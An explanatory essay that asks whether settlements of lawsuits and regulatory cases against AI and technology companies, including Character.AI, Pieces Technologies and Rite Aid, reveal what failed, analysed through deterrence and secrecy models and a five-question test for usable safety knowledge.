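# Do negotiated settlements teach the AI industry anything about failures?

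## What settlements are and what they could teach

A negotiated settlement is an agreement that ends a legal claim or investigation without a full trial or a contested ruling. Most cases that governments and injured people bring against companies end this way, and cases against AI companies are doing the same. In January 2026, for example, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle lawsuits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for suicides and psychological harm among their children. The terms remain undisclosed, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

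Two questions about deals like this are whether they deter misconduct by the company that signs or by its competitors, and whether anyone else can learn from them what went wrong. The second question matters because AI developers build similar products by similar methods, so a fault in one company's chatbot may well exist in its competitors' chatbots too. A lawsuit or investigation is also one of the few occasions when someone outside the company can legally demand its internal records.

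### Who brings the cases, and why most of them settle

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, does much of this work at the federal level. It enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, and unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can win under either definition without establishing why a model misbehaved, so its settlements are less likely to include that explanation.

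The agency can nonetheless collect a great deal. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency sent each company a subpoena of more than 50 pages after a series of safety incidents, asking for marketing materials and internal documents, among other things. Little of what the agency collects this way reaches the public. Investigations are generally non-public until the agency files a complaint, according to the FTC's guide to its powers (2025), although it may publish parts of what it collects when disclosure serves the public interest.

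State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, enforce their states' consumer-protection laws. A memo from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026), links their growing activity to the federal government's retreat from some areas of enforcement. In October 2026, at least eight states sued OpenAI. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports Iowa's allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or themselves.

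Counts of state "AI enforcement" need care because they can include guidance and statements of priorities, which have no defendant. Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) covers 307 state activities on privacy, security and AI from 2020 to April 2026, of which 36 concerned AI. Seven of the 12 AI entries from the first four months of 2026 were of this kind.

Prosecutors get involved when a company may have committed a crime, such as misleading officials who investigate an accident. Injured people and their families sue for money, and in the Character.AI cases their claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability. One event can lead to several of these actions at once. After a mother sued Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Illinois and other states opened investigations of the company, and the FTC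 began a wider inquiry into how chatbots affect children and teenagers.

Both sides have reason to settle because a trial is slow and expensive, and either may lose. A company facing an FTC complaint will generally choose to negotiate, and the talks typically take a few months, according to the *Guide to FTC Privacy Enforcement* (2017) from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The pressure to settle is greater in criminal cases. *DPA Discounts*, by Haugh and McCartney, explains that a conviction can do serious collateral damage to a company that works in a regulated industry or sells to the government, and that an indictment alone can sometimes ruin one. Almost 96% of organisations that federal prosecutors formally charged pleaded guilty, according to 2021 figures. The standard example of the danger is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after its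 conviction in the Enron era. Some scholars doubt that convictions destroy companies, but that case has influenced negotiations between prosecutors and defence lawyers ever since.

Settling can also be cheap. Troutman found a payment in only 63 of 259 state investigations and actions. The median payment was $530,000, excluding the 12 payments of $40 million or more. The dataset has no closing dates, so some of the 196 cases without a payment may still be open. Troutman also points out that the larger cost is often changing the company's operations, which can take years.

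### The instruments

**A private settlement** is a contract between the company and the people suing it. The plaintiffs drop their claims, usually for money, and the judge often only has to close the case. In the Florida case against Character.AI, the court dismissed the suit once the parties reported their agreement and gave them 90 days to finalise it or, for good cause, reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Judges must approve the deal in class actions and in many claims on behalf of children. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) noted that the Character.AI settlements still needed court approval. The public can normally read the original complaint but not the settlement terms. If the company breaks the deal, the plaintiffs can sue for breach of contract.

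**An assurance of voluntary compliance** is a written promise to a state attorney general that ends a consumer-protection investigation. The rules differ by state. Under the Texas statute (FindLaw, *Texas Business and Commerce Code*, 2024), the state files the assurance with a district court, which must approve it. The assurance is not an admission of a past violation, but if the company later breaks its terms, the breach is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove the state's case unless the company rebuts it. The state can reopen the matter at any time, and injured individuals keep their right to sue. Massachusetts uses a similar agreement called an assurance of discontinuance. Kelley Drye's *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* describes one under which the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million in a case about fair lending and the use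 of AI in loan decisions.

Many of these deals are no-admit settlements, meaning the company does not admit the allegations. Only some let the company deny them later. For decades, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, made settling companies promise not to deny its allegations. But the healthcare AI company Pieces Technologies signed an assurance in Texas and then told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing".

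**A consent order** is a binding order whose terms the company has agreed with the agency or court. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. The company signs a consent agreement without admitting liability, accepts a final order and gives up its right to judicial review. The commission then invites public comment on the proposed order, normally for 30 days, and decides whether to make it final. No judge reviews an FTC deal made this way, but if the company later breaks the order, a federal court sets the civil penalty for each violation. Agencies that sue in court can also settle through an order that a judge signs.

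The case of Cox Media Group, a US media and marketing company, followed this route in 2026. The FTC alleged that Cox and two smaller firms sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to target advertisements based on conversations overheard by smart devices. The three companies agreed to pay $930,000, including $880,000 from Cox. Each future violation of the orders may cost up to $53,088. The FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August.

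**Non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) and deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs)** are the criminal-law form of settlement. Under an NPA, prosecutors file no charge as long as the company meets agreed conditions. Under a DPA, they file a charge and drop it later if the company meets the conditions. These usually include a financial penalty and often a reform of the company's compliance programme. Some agreements add a monitor, an independent person or firm that checks whether the company is complying. Companies normally accept as true a statement of facts describing the conduct.

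US courts do not review NPAs and give DPAs only narrow scrutiny, whereas in the UK and Singapore a DPA must be in the interests of justice and its terms must be fair, reasonable and proportionate (De Vita and Vozza, 2024, *The Ethics of Deferred Prosecution Agreements for MNEs Culpable of Foreign Corruption*). If a company breaks a DPA, the prosecution resumes.

Most of these agreements are public in some form. A registry run by two US law schools links to 629 of them, but they vary in how much detail they give. In the foreign-bribery cases that Haugh and McCartney studied, non-prosecution agreements often only summarized the penalty calculation.

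**A guilty plea** is the only kind of settlement here that ends in a conviction. The company admits the crime, usually in return for a lower penalty, and a judge must accept the plea and sentence the company. A company that breaks its plea agreement risks having prosecutors revive charges they had agreed to drop, and one that violates its probation can be resentenced.

| Instrument | Judge's role | What the public can normally read | If the company breaks the terms |
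|---|---|---|---|
| Private settlement | Closes the case; approves class actions and many children's claims | The complaint, rarely the terms | The other side sues on the contract |
| Assurance of voluntary compliance (Texas) | Approves the assurance | The assurance | The breach is prima facie evidence of a violation |
| Consent order (FTC) | None at first; sets penalties for later violations | The complaint and the order | A civil penalty for each violation |
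| NPA | None | Usually the agreement and a statement of facts | Prosecutors can file charges |
| DPA | Narrow in the US, closer in the UK and Singapore | The charge, the agreement and a statement of facts | The prosecution resumes |
| Guilty plea | Accepts the plea and passes sentence | The charge, the plea agreement and the sentence | Dropped charges can return; a new sentence can follow a probation violation |

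### Deterrence is not learning

Specific deterrence is a penalty's effect on the later conduct of the company that received it, and general deterrence is its effect on the conduct of other companies. The US Justice Department instructs its prosecutors to consider whether a charge would serve punishment, protection of the public, "specific and general deterrence", and rehabilitation, but its list does not include telling other companies what went wrong.

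Learning here means that somebody finds out something about a failure. Learning and deterrence can each occur without the other. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses for children. The state fines the developer, which withdraws the dosing feature, and its frightened competitors withdraw theirs. The fine has deterred both the developer and its competitors, but nobody knows whether the fault lay in the training data, in a missing check on the patient's weight or in the way nurses phrased their questions. The same fault could easily recur in another feature.

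Now suppose the developer publishes a full analysis of the fault and the state closes the case without a penalty. Competitors learn about the fault and can test their own products for it and repair them. But they have no more reason to fear the state than before, and a careless competitor can ignore the analysis.

Character.AI's conduct roughly fits the first half of that example. In October 2025, as lawsuits against it mounted, it announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. The timing is consistent with deterrence, though regulatory scrutiny and bad publicity may have mattered as much as the lawsuits. Other developers can learn from the ban that one company no longer thought such chats with minors were worth the risk, but not what in the system had produced the alleged conversations or whether a narrower fix would have prevented them. The change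 was also not binding. When Character.AI went into bankruptcy a year later, a coalition of 40 attorneys general objected that its limits on minors were not compulsory and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

Even a compulsory change binds only the company that signs a settlement. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement covering claims by nearly every state. Levy notes that Meta quickly urged its competitors, which the settlement did not bind, to adopt similar measures.

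FTC law has a stricter version of this limit. If the FTC proves in a contested administrative case that a practice is unfair or deceptive, it can later seek civil penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing. It cannot do that based on a consent order. So when the FTC settles a case, it gives up one direct way to deter other companies.

Arguably, outsiders still learn from settlements. Troutman argues that state attorneys general use them to spell out what they consider unlawful and what they expect of companies, often in far more detail than the statutes do. This helps a company's lawyers understand how regulators read the law, but an engineer who wants to know why a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself needs other information.

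### A test for usable safety knowledge

Usable safety knowledge is information from which another developer can learn what failed, why, how often, and what fixed it. A settlement provides this knowledge if an outsider can find the answers to five questions in it.

1. What failed?
2. What was the cause?
3. How often did it fail?
4. What did the company change?
5. What evidence is there that the change worked?

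The dosing chatbot shows why the answers need to be specific. A useful answer to the first question is "It gave adult doses for children when the record contained no weight," because a competitor can test its own system for the same fault. "The product gave unsafe advice" is too vague for that. Knowing the cause helps the competitor work out where else to look, and knowing the rate helps it decide how much testing to do. A fault that appears once in 50 conversations will show up in ordinary testing, but one that appears once in a million probably won't. A count of bad answers needs a total alongside it, since 30 in 1,000 is a far higher rate than 30 in 10 million.

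The last two questions belong together because companies under investigation change many things at once, some of them for show, and a competitor can't tell which changes mattered from a list without results. Evidence that a repair worked takes time to collect and will seldom exist on the day the parties sign, so the fifth question can usually be answered only if the settlement requires later testing and somebody publishes the results.

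Here, a settlement includes the complaint, the order, any statement of facts and any monitor's report, provided the public can read them. It does not include a company's separate blog post, even if the lawsuit prompted it. Allegations have some value because another developer can check them against its own product, but they are one side's account, and in a settlement where the company admits nothing, nobody has tested them.

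The Cox Media Group case illustrates the test. The FTC answered the first question precisely: the service never listened to anyone, used no voice data and consisted of email lists that the companies bought from data brokers and resold at a markup. The second and third questions barely apply, because the product did not exist as described. The orders answer the fourth only for advertising, by forbidding the companies to misrepresent their services, their use of voice data and their ability to target places. Customers are due partial refunds, which were a large part of the settlement's purpose. A developer of a real speech-recognition system would learn nothing useful from the case.

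## What economic theory predicts about fines and secrecy

Economists usually analyse a decision to break the law like any business decision, by comparing the likely gain with the likely loss. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and money elsewhere.

### When a fine deters

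For a company that cares only about its average result, a fine deters a violation when

p × F > g

where p is the company's chance of having to pay, F is the fine and g is the gain from the violation.

Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping safety tests and has a 10% chance of being fined. A $5 million fine then has an expected cost of only $0.5 million, and the fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter the developer. Better detection alone would not make the $5 million fine a deterrent, because a company certain to pay it would still come out $5 million ahead. At the same 10% chance, the median payment of $530,000 that Troutman found in state cases would deter only violations worth less than $53,000.

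A regulator may want to stop only the violations that do more harm than good. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, set the fine for this purpose at the harm divided by the probability that the violation is detected. If skipping the tests causes $30 million of harm and has a 10% chance of being detected, the fine is $300 million. The developer then expects to pay $30 million and skips the tests only if it gains more than that. Both the harm and the probability are hard to estimate for AI products, because a teenager's death is difficult to price and nobody knows how many violations go unnoticed.

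In this model, doubling the chance of being fined has the same effect as doubling the fine. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction matters more than the punishment, and shows that this would be true of offenders who like taking risks. Polinsky and Shavell point out that deterrence depends on the chance a company believes it faces. A settlement that competitors never hear about does not change their estimate of that chance.

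A fine also can't take more than a company owns. If a start-up has $20 million and a 10% chance of being caught, its expected penalty never exceeds $2 million, however large the fine. One solution is to penalise the dangerous act instead of waiting for the harm. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a company stores chemicals in a substandard tank, and the state can fine it for the tank or for a spill. If skipping a test creates a 5% chance of $200 million in harm, and the regulator always notices, a $10 million fine for skipping it, which the start-up could pay, deters as well as a $200 million fine for the harm.

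A company can also lose business through bad publicity (R) and face a legal bill (C), so the condition becomes p × (F + R + C) > g. If R is $90 million and C is $10 million, a $5 million fine brings the total to $105 million. With p at 10%, the expected loss is $10.5 million, slightly more than the developer saved. A small fine can therefore matter, but only because lost business makes up most of the total, and how much business the company loses depends on what the public finds out.

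### How settling changes the calculation

A company settles because it expects a trial to be worse. Suppose it thinks it has a 60% chance of losing at trial and being fined $20 million, and that its lawyers would cost $3 million whether it wins or loses. Its expected loss from a trial is $15 million, so it will not pay more than that to settle. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that settlements dilute deterrence, although the state may be able to make up for this by raising the penalties.

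Settlements can also let the companies that did the most harm pay too little. A company often knows how much harm it did when the agency does not, and settlements then tend to reflect the average harm. For example, two chatbot developers may face similar public complaints, though one has records of 20 dangerous conversations and the other has records of 2,000. If the agency settles before it reads the records, both may pay about the same, and neither settlement will show how often the chatbot failed.

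Rewarding companies that report themselves could in principle avoid this problem. If the fine is $100 million and the chance of detection is 10%, a company that keeps quiet expects to pay $10 million. If the agency fines companies that confess slightly less than that, the company does better by confessing, and the law deters violations about as well as before. The agency no longer has to find the violation itself, and early notice may limit the damage, as when a company reports an oil spill in time to contain it.

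Confession has costs besides the fine. In the earlier example, these were $90 million of lost business and $10 million of legal bills. If a public confession makes those losses certain, it costs the company $100 million even with no fine, while silence costs it an expected $20 million. No discount on the fine can close that gap, which is an argument for letting companies make some reports in confidence.

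### Why companies pay for silence

Private lawsuits create a market for secrecy. *Hush money* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models a company that has harmed one person, who sues, and perhaps a second, who does not yet suspect it. A trial is certain to alert the second person. An open settlement is less likely to do so, and a confidential settlement is the least likely.

Suppose a second lawsuit would cost the company $10 million, and the chance of one is 50% after an open settlement but 20% after a confidential one. Confidentiality is then worth $3 million to the company, and the first plaintiff can bargain for a share. Part of that money in effect comes from the second victim, who may never be compensated. Early plaintiffs in the model are always better off when settlements can be secret, while later plaintiffs are worse off.

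*Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) gives the example of a chemical leak at a Xerox plant near Webster, New York. Xerox told residents that the leak posed no long-term health risk. Two families later sued over illnesses that included a rare cancer in a teenage girl. In 1988 Xerox paid them about $4.75 million and relocated them without admitting liability. The judge sealed the court records and barred everyone involved from discussing the matter publicly. According to the paper, the order also limited the victims' ability to cooperate with public health agencies.

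The Xerox model assumes that one victim's case reveals little about the next, since a leak may have caused one illness and not another. Cases about AI products will often be more closely related, because the same AI model serves every user. *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2002) studies related cases and finds that secrecy leaves the average plaintiff worse off and the average defendant better off. In the Xerox model, secrecy can leave either side better or worse off.

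They illustrate it with a lawsuit by 178 residents of two North Carolina trailer parks, who accused the oil company Conoco of letting petrol leak into their drinking water. Conoco settled partway through the trial, and the court sealed the terms. A clerk mistakenly gave a copy to a newspaper reporter, and the paper published the main details. The court held the reporter and the paper in contempt. It based the civil penalty on what the disclosure would probably cost Conoco in later suits, more than fifty of which were pending. An appeals court later reversed the contempt findings on procedural grounds.

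Outsiders can't infer much from a company's decision to settle in secret. In the 2002 model, confidential deals attract a wide range of defendants, not just the most culpable. Consumers may not even know that a case existed. Baker and Malani, in *Does Accuracy Improve the Information Value of Trials?*, assume that consumers can't tell a company that has settled from one that has never been sued. Under that assumption, more accurate courts inform consumers better only if producers go to trial. In the Character.AI cases, however, the families' complaints were public before the confidential settlements, so secrecy could hide only the terms and the unpublished evidence.

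### A model of secrecy and product safety

These models take the harm as given. *Secrecy and Safety* goes further and asks whether secrecy makes the products themselves more dangerous. It follows one company through two periods of sales:

1. The company pays t for a technology without knowing how safe it is. Safety, θ, is the probability that a customer uses the product without harm, and the average technology has safety μ.
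2. It sells the product to N customers. Those who suffer harm complain, and because only the company sees all the complaints, only the company can work out θ.
3. It either keeps the technology or pays t again for a new one, which is again of unknown safety. Customers can see which it did.
4. It sells to customers a second time. Under openness they know the safety of a technology it has kept. Under confidentiality they have to guess, using the price and the fact that the company kept it.

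When settlements are public, the company bears the full loss from each harm, including the injury and what both sides spend on settling. It pays part of this loss through settlements, and customers lower the price they are willing to pay by the rest.

Replacing a technology prevents N × (μ − θ) harms on average, each worth L. The company therefore keeps the old technology when the harms that a replacement would prevent are worth less than t, which means when

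θ > μ − t/(N × L)

Suppose average safety is 0.90, a replacement costs $5.6 million (t), the company has 10,000 customers (N), and each harm causes a loss of $11,200 (L). Then t / (N × L) is 0.05, so the company replaces any product with safety below 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. At 0.85, a replacement would prevent 500 harms, and the $5.6 million in avoided losses would equal its cost.

The threshold is lower under confidentiality. The formula is the same, but L is smaller because victims who can't share information are less likely to have enough evidence for a viable case, so the two sides spend less on settling. Suppose each injury costs the victim $10,000 and each settlement costs the two sides a combined $2,000. If 60% of victims have viable cases under openness, L is $10,000 + 0.6 × $2,000, or $11,200 as before. If confidentiality cuts the share to 20%, L falls to $10,400 and the threshold to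 about 0.846. A technology with safety 0.848 would then be kept under confidentiality but dropped under openness.

This difference is small and comes only from the change in legal spending. In this version of the model, the company bears the full cost of injuries even when it pays less compensation, because customers who expect less compensation pay less for the product. Daughety and Reinganum accept that, when only customers can get hurt, both thresholds are the right ones for society given the cost of litigation.

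Secrecy does more damage by hiding from customers how safe a product is. A company with a safer product charges more for it, but a company with a less safe one could copy the price, so customers buy less often when the price is high. The safest products therefore lose the most sales. The average safety of the products sold is lower than under openness, even if secrecy has no effect on how many victims can prove their cases. Average safety can also fall from the first period to the second, most easily when replacement is expensive and customers don't value the product much.

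That version depends on the company having another profitable use for its technology, such as making vitamins with equipment that also makes medicines. Companies with better technology then have less to fear from lost sales. If the other use isn't profitable enough, all companies charge the same price, and customers can't tell good products from bad. Customers know that the company chose to keep its technology, so they assume the technology is better than average and pay more for the product. Products made with the worst technology a company keeps also sell at that price, so keeping a dangerous product becomes more tempting and the threshold drops further.

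Products can also hurt people who aren't customers, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with a faulty part. Some of their losses go uncompensated and aren't reflected in the price, so the company keeps technologies it ought to replace, whether its settlements are open or secret.

### Openness by choice or by law

In this model, a company may prefer openness because its customers would no longer be wary. If secrecy doesn't reduce the number of viable claims, the company would always pay something to commit itself to openness. The more claims secrecy suppresses, the less the company would pay, and at some point it may prefer secrecy even if openness is free. The commitment also has to be believable, so the company will choose openness only if a credible audit costs less than openness is worth to it.

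Daughety and Reinganum cite General Electric as evidence that companies will pay for such audits. From 1963, it used an accounting firm to verify that it gave earlier buyers of its turbine generators the same price cuts as later ones. But that audit concerned prices, and it stabilised competition with Westinghouse until the Justice Department objected. Daughety and Reinganum acknowledge that few companies, if any, have committed themselves to openness about product liability.

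The alternative is to ban confidential settlements. The federal judges in South Carolina agreed to stop sealing them, but parties can still sign a private contract to keep quiet. Moss, in *Illuminating secrecy*, adds that no ban could effectively cover deals made before a lawsuit is filed. A ban might therefore encourage earlier settlements, which save legal costs but leave the public without even a complaint to read. More data on settlements, however, would help later parties value their cases and help consumers avoid the dangerous products instead of a whole industry. Moss concludes that economics can't predict the net effect and so gives no general reason to oppose a ban. *Hush money* opposes a uniform rule and leaves the choice to judges.

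### How well the model fits AI products

The model has one seller, and customers can infer something about safety from the price. AI developers compete, and many chatbots are free, so users can't judge their safety by price. The AI market is closer to the version of the model in which all products look alike, where secrecy does more harm.

The company in the model is also strictly liable, so it owes compensation for harm its product caused even if it was careful. The claims against Character.AI included negligence, which requires proof of carelessness. If fewer victims can win compensation, more of the loss falls on customers. In the model, this makes customers warier of secretive companies, which makes openness more attractive to the company. This effect requires customers to know enough to be wary, and the authors thought that most consumers were only beginning to notice how common confidential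 settlements were.

Another assumption is that every victim knows about the harm and its size, and complains. Someone who takes bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect it with the harm that followed. An AI developer may therefore know less about its failures than the company in the model does, or it may know more if it keeps records of conversations and searches them for failures that nobody reported.

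The company's scale also matters. With 100 million customers, a $1 billion replacement cost and the same losses per harm, the threshold is within 0.001 of the average under either regime. Secrecy lowers the threshold by only about 0.00007, but with that many customers, the worst technology the company would keep would still harm nearly 7,000 more people.

The model includes no other developers, which is its most important limit for studying what they learn. In the model, openness reveals how often the product causes harm but not why, and the company replaces a bad technology by drawing a new one at random, without learning anything from the failure. The model therefore supports openness as a way to give companies better incentives, but it provides little insight into sharing engineering knowledge.

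Hua and Spier (2005), in *Information and Externalities in Sequential Litigation*, model companies that might cause similar accidents and that adjust their precautions after watching the first case. The plaintiff and the first defendant have too little reason to produce the information these companies learn from, because much of the benefit goes to people outside the case. AI developers with similar products are in the position of the later companies if they can learn from the first case which precaution to take.

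### The case against settling

The legal scholar Owen Fiss made the best-known attack on settlement in *Against Settlement* (1984). He calls settlement the civil equivalent of plea bargaining and objects first that the two sides are rarely equal. A poor plaintiff may need money at once or be unable to pay for a trial, and a rich defendant can anticipate the cost of the trial and reduce the offer accordingly. A family suing an AI company will often be in this position. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings can help, but Fiss thinks they help little because the plaintiff then depends on whether a lawyer wants to invest in the case.

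He also doubts that the people who agree to a settlement speak for everyone it affects. A chief executive may settle to avoid embarrassing disclosures that the shareholders would want to see. Engineers at other companies, whom nobody represents in the negotiations, might want to see them too.

Fiss's third objection seems especially relevant to AI. Settling avoids a trial, so the judge never makes findings about what went wrong. If a party later asks to change the order, the judge has nothing to compare the new situation with. One consent decree governed the US meatpacking industry for almost half a century. When a judge considered a request to modify it in 1960, he had to reconstruct the danger that had existed in 1920. An AI company could replace the model that caused the problem and make such a request within a year. Without findings, a court would struggle to say whether the danger had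 gone. Fiss gives little weight to findings the parties write themselves, since those are also part of the bargain.

Finally, a settlement prevents the court from interpreting the law. Fiss writes that society then "gets less than what appears, and for a price it does not know". In the 1970s, William Landes and Richard Posner argued that precedent is a public good, which people can use without having paid for it. A ruling on whether a chatbot counts as a product would guide other developers and future plaintiffs, but the two parties would pay for the litigation. Parties who settle to save that money have no reason to consider what the precedent is worth to others.

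A precedent may not explain a technical failure. A court could rule that a chatbot is a product without finding out why it gave a dangerous answer. Fiss's argument about findings is therefore more relevant to safety knowledge than his argument about interpreting the law, but findings help only if deciding the case required establishing what caused the failure.

### The case for settling

In a 1983 dissent that Fiss quotes, Justice William Rehnquist listed what the government has to weigh when it settles: the risk of losing, the need for a speedy resolution, the benefits already secured and the demands of other cases. The case concerned the settlement that broke up the telephone company AT&T. Rehnquist thought judges had no standard for balancing these factors against the benefits of a better deal. Speed matters when a dangerous product is still on sale, because an early agreement can change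 the product before a trial would have ended.

Settling also frees staff for other cases, which is a reason to doubt that settlements always weaken deterrence. Suppose 100 companies break the same rule, and an agency has enough staff either to win five trials with fines of $100 million each or to reach 50 settlements of $15 million each. With trials, each company has a 5% chance of paying $100 million, for an expected fine of $5 million. With settlements, each has a 50% chance of paying $15 million, for an expected payment of $7.5 million. The agency deters more by settling, even though each settlement is much more lenient than a trial, because it reaches ten times as many companies. Fiss compares a settlement with a full trial of the same case, but an overstretched agency that doesn't settle a case often can't pursue it at all.

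The parties can also agree on terms that a court might not order, such as independent testing or publication of the results. The company will accept them only if it still prefers the deal to a trial, so an agency that wants publication may have to offer a concession, such as a lower fine. At a 10% chance of detection, cutting a $5 million fine to $3 million reduces the expected penalty by only $0.2 million, and bad publicity from the published results may more than offset that reduction.

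## What published AI settlements reveal about the failures behind them

In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, over a claim about how often its AI made mistakes. Because the dispute was about an error rate, the settlement should do well on the five-question test. Pieces sells hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes, and at least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time, according to the HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is false content that a model states with confidence.

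### An error rate without a measurement

A severe hallucination rate depends on which errors the company classes as severe. Suppose reviewers check 200,000 summaries, find errors in 800, and class one of those errors as severe. The severe hallucination rate is then 1 in 200,000, even though 1 in 250 summaries contains an error. A stricter team might class 100 of the same errors as severe and report a rate of 1 in 2,000. Pieces said that its rates came from a severity-based classification system, and that the industry had no common system for AI summaries of hospital patients' records.

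Even if reviewers find no severe errors, they need to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. At a minute per summary, that takes 5,000 hours. So another developer would want to know how Pieces defined a severe error, how many summaries it checked and who checked them.

Texas's conclusion was much vaguer. Its investigation found that the accuracy claims "were likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. That finding would fit a true error rate of either 1 in 90,000 or 1 in 90. The HIPAA Journal's account includes no error rate measured by the state and no example of a faulty summary.

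The state filed the assurance in a Texas district court in late August 2024 and released its claims about the metrics in return for promises from Pieces, according to Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm. Pieces paid no penalty, although Privacy World notes that the law allows up to $10,000 per violation. Pieces agreed to define any metric it advertises and explain how it calculates it. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces can have an auditor substantiate its metrics instead, so even the hospitals may not find out how Pieces counts errors.

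Pieces must also give customers documents describing:

- the types of data and models behind its products
- their intended uses
- known or reasonably knowable risks to patients and healthcare providers
- misuses that make errors more likely

Hospital staff might learn from the documents, for instance, that the software handles long admissions badly, and check those summaries more carefully. But Pieces only has to give the documents to its customers, so a competitor building a similar product has no right to see them.

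The two sides disagree about what the case was about. The attorney general's office presented it as a matter of accuracy and safety. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the press release misrepresented the assurance, which the company said never mentions the safety of its products and deals only with how it reports hallucination rates. Without a measured rate, competitors can't tell whether the product was dangerous or the dispute was over definitions.

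The duties last five years at most. Pieces says the state can rescind the assurance on request as early as a year after it took effect. Texas Public Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58* lets the two parties rescind an assurance by agreement and lets a court void one for good cause.

### What the FTC alleged about Rite Aid

FTC cases come with a complaint, which usually contains far more about the failure. The fullest FTC complaint about an AI product concerns Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC (2023) alleged that cameras compared visitors' faces with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. The system sent an alert to employees' phones whenever the confidence score for a match passed a set threshold. Employees had instructions to approach most people on the list, ask them to leave and call the police if they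 refused.

The system produced thousands of false matches. In one case it matched a Black woman to a photo that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake.

The FTC attributed the errors to several practices:

- Rite Aid filled the watchlist with poor images, including stills from security cameras and photos of video monitors.
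- It did not test the system's accuracy before using it. Its first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification.
- Alerts generally left out the confidence score, so employees could not tell a weak match from a strong one.
- It told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the images indefinitely.

A longer watchlist produces more false alerts because every additional face is another chance of a false match. Suppose the system wrongly matches two faces once in a million comparisons. With 20,000 faces on the list, about 2% of innocent visitors will set off an alert, or 20 false alerts a day in a store with 1,000 visitors. If the store searched only for 200 local suspects, it would get one false alert every five days. The FTC did not publish a calculation like this, but its evidence is consistent with this one. Between December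 2019 and July 2020, the system generated more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the store that had put the person on the list.

The FTC also used distance to identify errors that nobody had recorded. It found more than 2,000 alerts that came too soon after an alert for the same person at another store for that person to have travelled between the two. One entry from a Los Angeles store set off over 30 alerts in New York and Philadelphia, each within 24 hours of an alert in California. Another set off over 900 in five days, across more than 130 stores. Any company that runs facial recognition at several sites can search its own logs for the same pattern without establishing who the visitors were. The FTC's evidence provided this safety lesson without an admission from Rite Aid.

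The evidence on race and sex is less direct. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they weren't. Alerts in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, as were alerts for people with typically feminine names. According to the FTC, alerts with low scores were more likely to be wrong. Rite Aid never tested whether accuracy varied between groups, so the complaint has no figures for the size of any difference.

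Nobody can calculate the overall error rate either, because employees mostly didn't record whether an alert was right and Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false matches. The company disagreed with the allegations and told The Record that they concerned a pilot programme in a limited number of stores.

The FTC also turned the case into guidance for other businesses. It pointed out that Rite Aid ignored its own policy on image quality and trained staff mainly to use the website and add people to the list. Retailers could act on all of this, but it is less useful to the software's developer, because the FTC described how a customer misused the product, not how the matching algorithm worked. The FTC also quoted the first vendor's contract without naming the vendor, so other customers couldn't tell from the quotation whether they were using the same software.

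### What the FTC alleged about Evolv and Workado

The FTC accused Rite Aid of unfair practices, so it had to explain how the system injured people. It accused Evolv, Workado and Cox Media Group of deception. How much a deception case reveals about the technology depends on how the FTC tries to disprove the company's claim. In the Cox case, it was enough that the advertised listening technology did not exist.

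Evolv sells scanners that screen people for weapons at schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, there was a "50% false alarm rate," according to the FTC's summary. The FTC did not define the rate there, so it could mean that half of the alarms were false or that half of the people scanned set off false alarms.

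That ambiguity matters a lot to a school. Suppose 1,000 students arrive and none has a weapon. If the 50% figure means that the scanner flags half of harmless people, staff have to search 500 students. If it means that half of all alarms are false, they might search only a handful. A developer can't use the figure without knowing which meaning is correct.

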